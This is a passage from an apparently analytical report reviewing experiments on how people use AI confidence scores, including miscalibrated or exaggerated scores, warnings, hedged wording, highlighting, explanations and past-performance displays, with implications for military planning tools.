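The calculation assumes that officers apply a threshold exactly. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to scores that are too high or too low. In two online experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's suggestion, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and could change their answer.

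People working alone got about 65% of the photos right. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time in every group. Only its displayed confidence differed, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the group's average. Each group had 42 people, who did ten practice photos, answered a survey about the AI and then did 30 more photos without feedback. In the first experiment, they got no feedback on the practice photos either. In the second, Li and colleagues gave participants feedback on the practice photos and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

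| Average displayed confidence | Explanation and feedback | Noticed the miscalibration | Switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
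| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice, or slightly more. With calibrated scores, people's accuracy rose 11.9 points, from 65% to about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%. With miscalibrated scores, it rose to only about 72%, little better than if they had copied the AI every time.

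When scores were too high, people over-relied on the advice, switching to wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% when scores were calibrated. When scores were too low, people under-relied on it, and the share of right suggestions they did not switch to rose from 73% to 83%. These last two figures overstate how often people rejected right advice, because they apparently include photos that the participant had already got right, where there was nothing to switch.

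Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Most thought the scores were about right.

A ten-point error is realistic for a language model, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found an average overconfidence of nine points. But Li and colleagues' script was "calibrated" only in that its average confidence matched its accuracy, and they do not report whether right answers had higher scores than wrong ones. They also warn that people may be more cautious in medical or military decisions than with city photos.

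*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, but it concerns a different fault. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a scripted AI whose confidence was shown as high, medium or low. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the eight puzzles where the label matched the answer (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was reversed. The paper calls these two kinds of puzzle calibrated and miscalibrated, but a single answer can't be either, and the study varied something closer to discrimination.

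When the AI gave a correct answer with low confidence, participants who had first answered wrong kept their own answer far more often than they switched to the AI's. In the pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles on their own, so many turned down help they needed. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the puzzles themselves.

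Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice without a score, so neither shows directly that a bad score is worse than none. Older studies that made the comparison had mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice with confidence scores improved diagnosis more than advice without them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes two others. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. Barbosa and colleagues (2022) found that showing probabilities for ambiguous animal pictures brought no significant improvement and sometimes made people more sceptical.

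A score may also have little effect on what people do. *AI, Take the Wheel* found in an experiment that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation beside it. If users mostly ignore a score, its errors do little damage, but there is little reason to display it.

### Telling users that the scores are wrong

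A designer who can't fix a score might warn users about it instead. Li and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. Participants had to stay on the warning page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood. After each practice photo, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the practice round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

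The warning and feedback made more participants aware of the miscalibration (about three quarters now identified it), but did not improve the results. With the overconfident AI, people switched to wrong suggestions less often (32% instead of 41%), but they also passed up more right ones. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be chance.

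Participants who were warned that the underconfident AI was right more often than its scores suggested had reason to follow it more. Yet they trusted its predictions less than the unwarned group did, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. They seem to have concluded that the AI's answers were less reliable because its scores were inaccurate.

The warning's wording may have contributed, because its examples exaggerated the error. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and underconfidence with the reverse. Both are errors of 20 points, twice the real one. The experiment also combined the warning with the feedback, so it can't show what either would do alone. A more exact warning might do better, but a team that knows the size and direction of the error can correct the score instead of warning users about it.

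Longer experience with feedback does help people. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice with one of four kinds of confidence score. In each round, participants watched moving dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour was more numerous along with its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The two colours were equally numerous, so the score was the only useful information. Participants learned the outcome immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgment.

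| Kind of score | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with scores that were too high or too low did as well as people with standard ones. Li and Steyvers describe what they learned with the formula

$$\text{logit}(v) = b + w\,\text{logit}(c)$$

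where $c$ is the displayed confidence and $v$ is the accuracy the participant expects. This has the same form as Platt scaling, except that the participant does the fitting. After each round, the participant compares $v$ with the outcome and adjusts $b$, the general level of trust, and $w$, the weight given to differences in the score. At the start, people treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. In the overconfident group, the average values of $b$ and $w$ imply that people read a displayed 60% as about 70% at first and as about 32% after 50 rounds.

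Users were right to discount a 60% score, because answers shown at 60% in that group were almost always wrong. The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Most language models' scores separate them far less well. With a weaker score, users would learn less from each outcome, so learning would take longer.

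In the group shown reversed scores, 44% of people did not reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Words of certainty may cause a similar problem, since Rathi and colleagues cite findings that English-language models are less accurate when they use them. Users can learn to adjust for a score that is consistently too high, but many can't adjust for one that is higher when the answer is less likely to be correct.

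Feedback about a language model's answers can also change how far people follow it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often a model talked people out of a belief. Without feedback, the model succeeded 89% of the time when people had been unsure of their first answer and 44% of the time when they had been confident. Even after other participants learned that the model had argued for a false position four rounds in a row, it still persuaded 61% of those who had been unsure. It persuaded only 21% of those who had been very confident, which was not significantly more than chance.

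### When exaggerated scores improved decisions

If people misread calibrated scores, a designer could distort the scores to offset the mistake. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, on the premise that people often can't use calibrated confidence properly, and got better decisions. They collected about 7,900 responses to two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. Participants answered by moving a pointer on a scale, saw where the advice fell on the same scale, and could then move the pointer again. Depending on the task, they adjusted their response only 35% to 56% of the time.

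From these data, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of the user with two stages. If $r_1$ is the first response and $r_2$ the final one, then

$$r_2 = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{with probability } 1-a \\ r_1 + \Delta & \text{with probability } a \end{cases}$$

One small neural network predicts $a$, the chance that the user reacts to the advice at all, and another predicts $\Delta$, the size of the shift. Both use the displayed confidence, the first response, and facts about the user such as age and sex. Vodrahalli and colleagues then looked for the display that would make the simulated users' final answers as accurate as possible. If the advice favours an option with confidence $c$, the display shows

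$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,\text{logit}(c) + \beta\bigr), \qquad \alpha, \beta \ge 0$$

This is Platt scaling again, but with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted so that users make the best decisions. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, 55% becomes 77%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. The fitted $\beta$ was large, so even advice that was barely better than a coin toss was shown with fairly high confidence.

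Displaying a higher confidence than the advice gives can help users answer correctly. For example, a user might be 75% sure that a painting is Baroque, while the advice gives a 70% chance that it is Renaissance. If the user moves halfway toward the advice, their probability of Renaissance rises from 25% to 47.5%, and they still answer Baroque. If the display shows 86% instead, the same move brings it to about 56%, and they switch to Renaissance. Switching is usually an improvement if the advice is much more accurate than the user, as it was for paintings, where people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice 90%.

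In the main test, 50 new participants from the United States did each task and were randomly assigned to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration raised final accuracy on nearly all of the tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues then used the same formula with people in the United Kingdom, where final accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

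The "AI" in these experiments was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was already roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. The experiments gave users no feedback on individual questions, included no expert tasks, and did not follow people over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method is not currently suitable for practical use.

Nizri and colleagues tried a distortion that needs no data about the tool's own users. It relies on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory's standard formula is

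$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\bigl(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, which an earlier survey found for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. Nizri and colleagues applied an approximate inverse of the formula so that people would perceive roughly the model's original probability. They tested this on 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast and 175 deciding whether to approve loans.

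Calibration cut the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but on its own it made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Adding the distortion made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely in both tasks. This supports the idea that people underreact to calibrated probabilities. But Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between decisions and predictions, which does not show whether exaggerating the probabilities would help people decide better.

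### Whether a display should exaggerate

The obvious objection to an exaggerated score is that it deceives the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the AI in their experiments can mislead people, and say they wanted to show why designers should account for human behaviour. They also partly defend the exaggeration as a nudge. If people don't grasp what 70% implies, a higher number may bring them closer to the right decision than the true score would.

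That defence is strongest when everyone uses the number for the same decision, but staff officers use it for different ones. Suppose the display shows 80% for answers that are right 60% of the time. An officer for whom an error is 4 times as bad as a check has a threshold of 75%, and will accept these answers even though 40% of them are wrong and accepting them is, on average, 1.6 times as bad as checking them. Displaying 60% would let each officer apply a threshold that fits the task. An officer may also copy the number into an intelligence product, where 80% becomes "very likely" under the US standards, for a reader the designer never considered.

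Exaggeration can also distort users' confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the confidence an AI displays. This shift worsens self-assessment for people who are already overconfident but less so than the AI. An exaggerated display would put more people in that position.

The benefit may not last either. Vodrahalli and colleagues assume that users keep reacting to scores the same way, but Li and Steyvers' participants learned within 50 rounds to discount scores that were too high. Users who get feedback could therefore correct for the exaggeration, and those who discover that it was deliberate could lose trust in the tool. Li and colleagues also worry that someone could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them, and they call for an industry standard on whether to allow it.

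If users form their own view first, an honest alternative is to correct the score for that view. A score can be calibrated on average and still be hard to combine with what the user knows. Suppose answers marked 80% are right 90% of the time when the officer already leans the same way, and 60% of the time when the officer leans the other way. An officer who disagrees with the tool needs to see the 60% figure. The tool can ask for the officer's view and how strongly they hold it, then apply a separate correction for each combination of view and strength, a method called multicalibration.

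In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game with 703 people to test whether AI confidence scores help more when they fit people's own confidence. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a hidden card, saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that it was red, and could then revise their guess. For some groups, the researchers biased which cards people saw, so that their confidence fitted the AI's better or worse. Among people whose first guess was the poorer one, those in the groups with a better fit ended with the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the group with the worst fit.

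Correcting the scores for that last group raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence was weak for people whose first guess had been poor. The correction also needed data from 302 additional people. In a planning tool, it would multiply the number of groups that need marked answers, so few teams could do it now. But unlike exaggeration, it gives the officer a number that is true for the case at hand.

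Evidence does support exaggerating confidence scores, but it comes from simple choices by civilians who had no way to check an answer. That evidence is too limited to justify showing military staff a score that the designer knows to be false.

### Why the experiments disagree

Li and colleagues found that overstated confidence made decisions worse, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found that it made them better. Both studies used city photos, partly from the same collection, and neither gave feedback during the main test. The biggest difference is the quality of the advice. In the first study, the advice was right 70% of the time, compared with about 65% for people working alone. In the second, it was right 87% of the time, compared with about 71%.

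What matters is who is more likely to be right when user and tool disagree. For a question with two options, if the tool is right with probability $t$, the user with probability $u$, and their errors are independent, the chance that the tool is right in a disagreement is

$$\frac{t(1-u)}{t(1-u) + (1-t)u}$$

| Task | Advice right | People right alone | Advice right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
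| Paintings (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 90% | 64% | 84% |
| Cities (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 87% | 71% | 74% |
| Incomes (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 78% | 70% | 60% |
| Sarcasm (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 78% | 73% | 57% |
| Cities, treated as a two-option task (Li and colleagues) | 70% | 65% | 56% |

The last column fits the results, though it is only a rough guide because people and tools tend to fail on the same hard questions. Almost anything that makes people follow the advice more will help with paintings, where exaggeration helped most. In Li and colleagues' task, following the advice in every disagreement would be little better than chance, so people needed a score they could use to decide which suggestions to take. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, exaggeration also helped more when the advice was more accurate, adding 0.7 points to final accuracy when it was right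 75% of the time and 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time.

User skill weakens the case for showing an imperfect score. If an officer is right 90% of the time on a familiar subject and the tool 70%, the tool is right in only about 21% of their disagreements. A score that is too high then pushes the officer to replace correct answers with wrong ones. None of the participants in these experiments were experts, so the results can't show how strongly experienced staff would resist that pressure.

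A miscalibrated score misleads users for longer when they don't find out whether the answers were right. Someone who uses a tool to look up runway lengths and soon learns whether each one was correct could adjust to a score that runs ten points too high. An analyst who asks about an adversary's intentions may never learn the answer, and so has no chance to adjust. Calibrating the score before displaying it therefore matters most for questions like the analyst's, which also have the fewest checked answers to calibrate on.

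None of these results fully applies to a planning tool, because the tool's errors can be much more serious. Most of the participants could only choose between their own answer and the tool's, and a mistake cost them a few cents at most. An officer can often look the answer up, and a wrong runway length can do far more harm than the delay of checking it. A score that is too high is therefore more dangerous than these experiments suggest, because it discourages the check that would have caught the error. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer could fit their formula with heavier penalties for serious mistakes, and that the best distortion may be to understate confidence for some users.

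## Choosing what the user sees

A team that has decided to show something about an answer's reliability can use a percentage or another form. The table lists six ways to present the runway answer and what the team has to know to justify each one.

| Form | Example | What the team has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70% likely to be right" | How often answers with that score are right, to within a few points |
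| High or low label | "Low: check first" | That answers marked high are right clearly more often than those marked low |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but the runway is 2,400 metres long" | The same as for a label |
| Highlighted passage | The figure 2,400 on a red background | That errors are more common in the highlighted words |
| Past performance | "20 of 25 similar answers were right" | The marks on earlier answers to similar questions |
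| Withheld answer | "No answer reliable enough to show" | How often the answers that remain are wrong |

The evidence on these forms comes from civilians, and the experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't add up to a ranking.

### Percentages and labels

A percentage gives the officer the most information. Someone who considers an error four times as bad as a check needs at least 75% confidence to skip the check, and can see at once whether an answer reaches that level. But a figure such as 87% also suggests that the team knows the accuracy to within a point. In the 100-answer test, the measured accuracy of the answers marked 90% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the data support nothing more precise than "about 70%", and a range would show the uncertainty better.

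"High" and "low" need less precision, as long as the answers marked high are right clearly more often. If the two groups have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ marked answers, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In the 100-answer test, the difference is 10 points (70% against 60%), which is smaller than the margin of 19. The test therefore can't show that answers labeled "high" are more accurate, and a label would be no easier to defend than a percentage. If a better score split the same answers into groups with 90% and 40% accuracy, the difference would be 50 points, well above the margin of 16.

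Labels are also unstable near the cut-off. Meyer and colleagues found that just rewording the request for a score can move an answer across a threshold. An officer might then see "high" become "low" where a display with percentages would have shown 82% become 77%, although the answer is the same. Meyer and colleagues recommend using scores to trigger outside checks and not as evidence that an answer is true.

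In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several of these forms on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person looked at one screenshot of a phone chat for at least 30 seconds. In it, a chatbot gave a right or wrong answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One group saw no indicator. The other groups saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a larger bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence.

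People rated high-confidence answers only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the form of the indicator made no reliable difference. Even the low-confidence answers scored above the midpoint, although a confidence of 30%, taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong. Labels and source icons produced about an eighth of a standard deviation more trust than percentages, but no indicator reliably changed trust compared with showing none.

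More trust isn't necessarily an improvement, since some participants were trusting a wrong answer. The screenshot experiment can't determine whether the extra trust did any harm, because participants couldn't check the answer and didn't have to act on it. Each person saw only one example, so the experiment measured first impressions.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. The indicator's form no longer had an effect, and the answer's correctness had the largest effect. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had been shown with high confidence, so Warren and colleagues suggest that designers prefer cautious indicators.

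People's ratings may have fallen further partly because high confidence had raised them before people learned the truth. Understating confidence also made people less accurate in Li and colleagues' experiment with city photos, where scores ten points too low reduced accuracy about as much as scores ten points too high.

Cautious percentages may also help train people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, mostly close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only its yes-or-no verdicts.

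Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average calibration error, on a measure where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy improved by about three points in all three groups. A school that trains analysts might use such a display, but an officer deciding about a runway needs the figure that matches how often the tool is right.

### What people take "85%" to mean

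Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with confidence scores. The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer agreed with its sources. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview without noticing any conflict.

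Each interpretation leads to a different decision about the runway. An officer who reads 85% as a probability expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong, and may look up the length before sending a heavy aircraft. An officer who reads it as agreement between sources may picture several documents that give the same figure, though the model may have consulted one or none. An officer who thinks the tool has already checked the figure will not check it again.

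The easiest remedy is to say on the screen what the score measures, such as "chance that this answer is right: 85%" instead of "85% confident". Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents and how the tool calculated it. They did not test whether an explanation stops users from misreading the score, so a team has to test this with its own users.

Users' stated preferences aren't enough to choose a form. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but percentages earned the least trust in the experiment. In a survey of 1,000 US users, also by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it would be important to know when an AI was unsure about health advice. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers, much less common than searching online or looking at the sources.

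### Probability words

Readers attach different numbers to words such as "likely", even though these words seem to suit a score that the team knows only roughly. Warren and colleagues note that people vary widely even in what they understand by "very confident". If two officers both need 75% confidence in a runway answer, but one takes "likely" to mean 60% and the other takes it to mean 85%, they will treat the same answer differently.

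US intelligence agencies deal with this by fixing the ranges. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the *Analytic Standards* that the first section introduced, lists seven levels of likelihood:

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
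| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges are wide enough for imperfect data. An accuracy of 70% measured on 50 marked answers has a margin of error of 13 points, so it runs from 57% to 83%. That is almost exactly the range of "likely", so 50 marked answers are just about enough to support a tool that prints "likely (55–80%)".

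Because each word covers a wide range, an officer who needs 75% confidence can't tell from "likely" whether to check. Small changes near a boundary also look large, since 79% is "likely" and 81% is "very likely". The words can also hide what little discrimination a score has. In the 100-answer test, the raw scores of 90% and 60% become "very likely" and "likely". After correction to 70% and 60%, both become "likely", so the officer sees the same word on every answer. Little is lost in this case, because the score had an AUC of only 0.555.

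Even when the ranges are correct, users can also mistake a model's score for the likelihood of an event or for what ICD 203 calls confidence, the strength of the basis for a judgment.

Suppose the tool answers that a bridge can carry a 60-tonne vehicle and gives this a score of 85%. If the score is calibrated on questions of this kind, "it is very likely that the bridge can carry the vehicle" is a fair translation. "We have high confidence that the bridge can carry the vehicle" would be misleading because it implies that the sources are good. The score could be 85% even if the model relied on one undated web page or only on its training.

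"High confidence", one of the labels Warren and colleagues tested, is therefore a poor choice for an intelligence tool. The tool could show "very likely to be right" on one line and the basis, such as "one source, dated March 2024", on another. This also follows the directive's rule against mixing the two in one sentence.

Confidence scores are easier to misread when the answer is a forecast. If the tool predicts that a brigade will not move tonight and shows 85%, the probability of a move is 15%. Someone who copies "85%" under the heading "brigade movement" has reversed the forecast. If the answer already contains a probability, such as "there is a 30% chance that the brigade will move", a separate score of 85% has no clear meaning, because one night's outcome can't show whether 30% was right. For a forecast, the tool should show a single probability, labeled with the event it refers to.

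### Hedged wording

A tool can express uncertainty in the answer itself instead of in a separate label. In the standard experiment on this, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from an invented AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

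Impersonal wording ("there is an uncertainty, but…") reduced reliance on wrong answers less than first-person wording did. A designer who avoids the first person as unsuitable for a military tool, or a translator who removes it, could lose much of the benefit without changing the meaning.

Later studies haven't settled how well hedges work in daily use. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that hedges lead users to verify an answer. They report positive effects on users' experience in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, but a better experience doesn't establish that people make fewer mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, in which the wording followed the model's confidence, suggested that readers would judge answers more accurately but not choose better ones themselves.

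A hedge needs only one or two cut-offs, so it works about as well as a label when the score is rough. Unlike a label, though, a hedge can add a false claim of its own. In Warren and colleagues' gardening example, the high-confidence wording was that plant experts agree on the best care. Some participants saw this above incorrect advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. People who saw such sentences with source icons gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer. If a language model writes the hedge, it could similarly invent agreement between sources, so it is safer for the tool to select from fixed sentences by score.

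The sentence can also tell the officer what to do next, as in "I'm not sure of this length; compare it with the airfield directory." In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), survey respondents disliked repeated general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct prompts to double-check or verify. The survey did not measure whether people then checked. Still, a general warning on every answer can't help anyone choose which answers to check.

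### Highlighting the doubtful part

Highlighting can, at least in principle, show an officer which sentence on a page to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three levels of detail with 192 US adults, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four. They could follow the links in its answers or search the web. All groups saw the same text, but with different additions:

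- One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- A third saw every word shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about it.
- The last group saw no scores.

The whole-answer and argument scores came from asking the model. The word scores came from token probabilities. For a word made of $n$ tokens with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the display used

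$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i\right)$$

If a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their geometric mean gives an uncertainty of 38%, while the least certain token alone would give 70%. This score also reflects the probability of the wording, which may have little to do with whether the claim is true. For example, if the model splits its probability between "roughly" and "about", the word is shown in red even though it isn't an error.

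| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| A score for each word | 73.0% | No reliable change | No reliable change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

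None of the displays improved accuracy. Word shading made people agree with the AI more often, although half its answers were wrong. This may be because a mostly unshaded answer looks as if it has already been checked. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them visual noise.

The diagram of arguments had a more worrying effect for a military tool. People who saw it checked outside sources much less and were no more accurate. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. An officer with a neat diagram of why a route is passable could make the same mistake.

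The three displays used uncalibrated scores and differed in both how the scores were obtained and how they were shown. Better scores might change the result. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers right.

In earlier research reviewed by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. What the tool highlights seems to matter. In an experiment illustrated in a Microsoft overview, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlighting code tokens to which a model assigned low probability with highlighting tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. According to Warren and colleagues, highlighting the likely edits helped programmers finish faster.

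For a planning document, the equivalent would be to highlight only the names, dates and figures that officers most often have to correct. If the score is rough, the tool could shade only the few least certain claims on a page. But the team should then mark a sample of unshaded claims as well, because officers will tend to treat those as safe.

### When an explanation works better than probabilities

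In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what people decided. In their language task, 80 science and engineering students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. The students were split into groups of 20, and each group saw ChatGPT-5's answers either alone or with one addition. Error recovery is the share of the model's wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one.

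| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing the model's probabilities helped students catch a few more of its errors but also led them to reject more of its right answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. Students who saw the model's explanations caught more errors and rejected fewer right answers. They were the only group to beat the 60% they would have got by always copying the model, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

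The model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Such a number can't help anyone find the error, however clear the display is. An explanation gave the students something to test against the question, since the question and the explanation both consisted of verbal arguments.

The results were different on a visual task, in which 100 students looked for the missing panel in a grid of shapes, again with an AI that was right on six of ten. Students got 24.6% right working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help, with the group shown probabilities scoring highest. That group also recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanation. The differences between forms of help were not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answer.

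The two tasks differed in several ways. The probabilities in the visual task came from a specialised image model and were often spread over several options, so they gave more warning of doubt. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than ChatGPT-5, and described in words a pattern that people had to see. Cohen and colleagues can't separate the effects of these differences, and each group had only 20 students.

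The language result also conflicts with some of the earlier evidence on explanations. Palod and colleagues' participants gained little from reading a model's reasoning, but most of them could not solve the problems themselves. Cohen and colleagues' students may have been better able to follow the arguments. For a planning tool, this suggests showing an explanation when the officer can check its steps against documents or a map. Otherwise, the explanation may raise the officer's confidence without improving accuracy. In another visual experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 27 students, explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

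Expert users can run into the same problem with scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players who wrote down an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final decision. In one case, one system suggested carbon with 93% confidence and the other suggested nitrogen with 87%, and nitrogen was right. When players and AI disagreed, choosing by the model's confidence did about as well as chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. A tool that combines several models should not show their percentages side by side until a team has calibrated each model, because 93% from one may mean less than 87% from another.

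### Showing past performance

If the score for an individual answer is unreliable, the tool can show its accuracy on earlier questions, either overall or on questions similar to the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 participants. Stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had done on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Those who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better, so a survey of users' understanding could have missed the benefit.

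A tool's overall accuracy, like any score that never varies, can't show which answers to check, but it can help people decide how far to rely on the tool in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who judged whether statements were lies gained from AI advice when they knew how accurate the AI was, but had no significant gain when they didn't. They relied less on poor advice and so avoided the losses it would have caused.

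Making an accuracy figure easier to understand may not be enough to make people rely on a system appropriately. He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy, but people who used the system to predict loan outcomes still relied on it too little, possibly because they overestimated their own ability.

An overall accuracy figure can also differ from the accuracy of anything the user will encounter. Cohen and colleagues told the students in their 27-person experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. That figure summarised two models, one 87.9% accurate and the other 62.5%. A planning tool that reports its average accuracy across easy lookups and hard estimates would mislead its users in the same way.

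A display based on similar cases avoids this. In the airfield example from the first section, all the errors concerned foreign airfields, so an officer who asks about one could see "20 of 25 answers about foreign airfields were right" instead of 90%. Counts also show how much evidence there is. Both "4 of 5" and "80 of 100" come to 80%, but the first is based on too few cases to be worth much.

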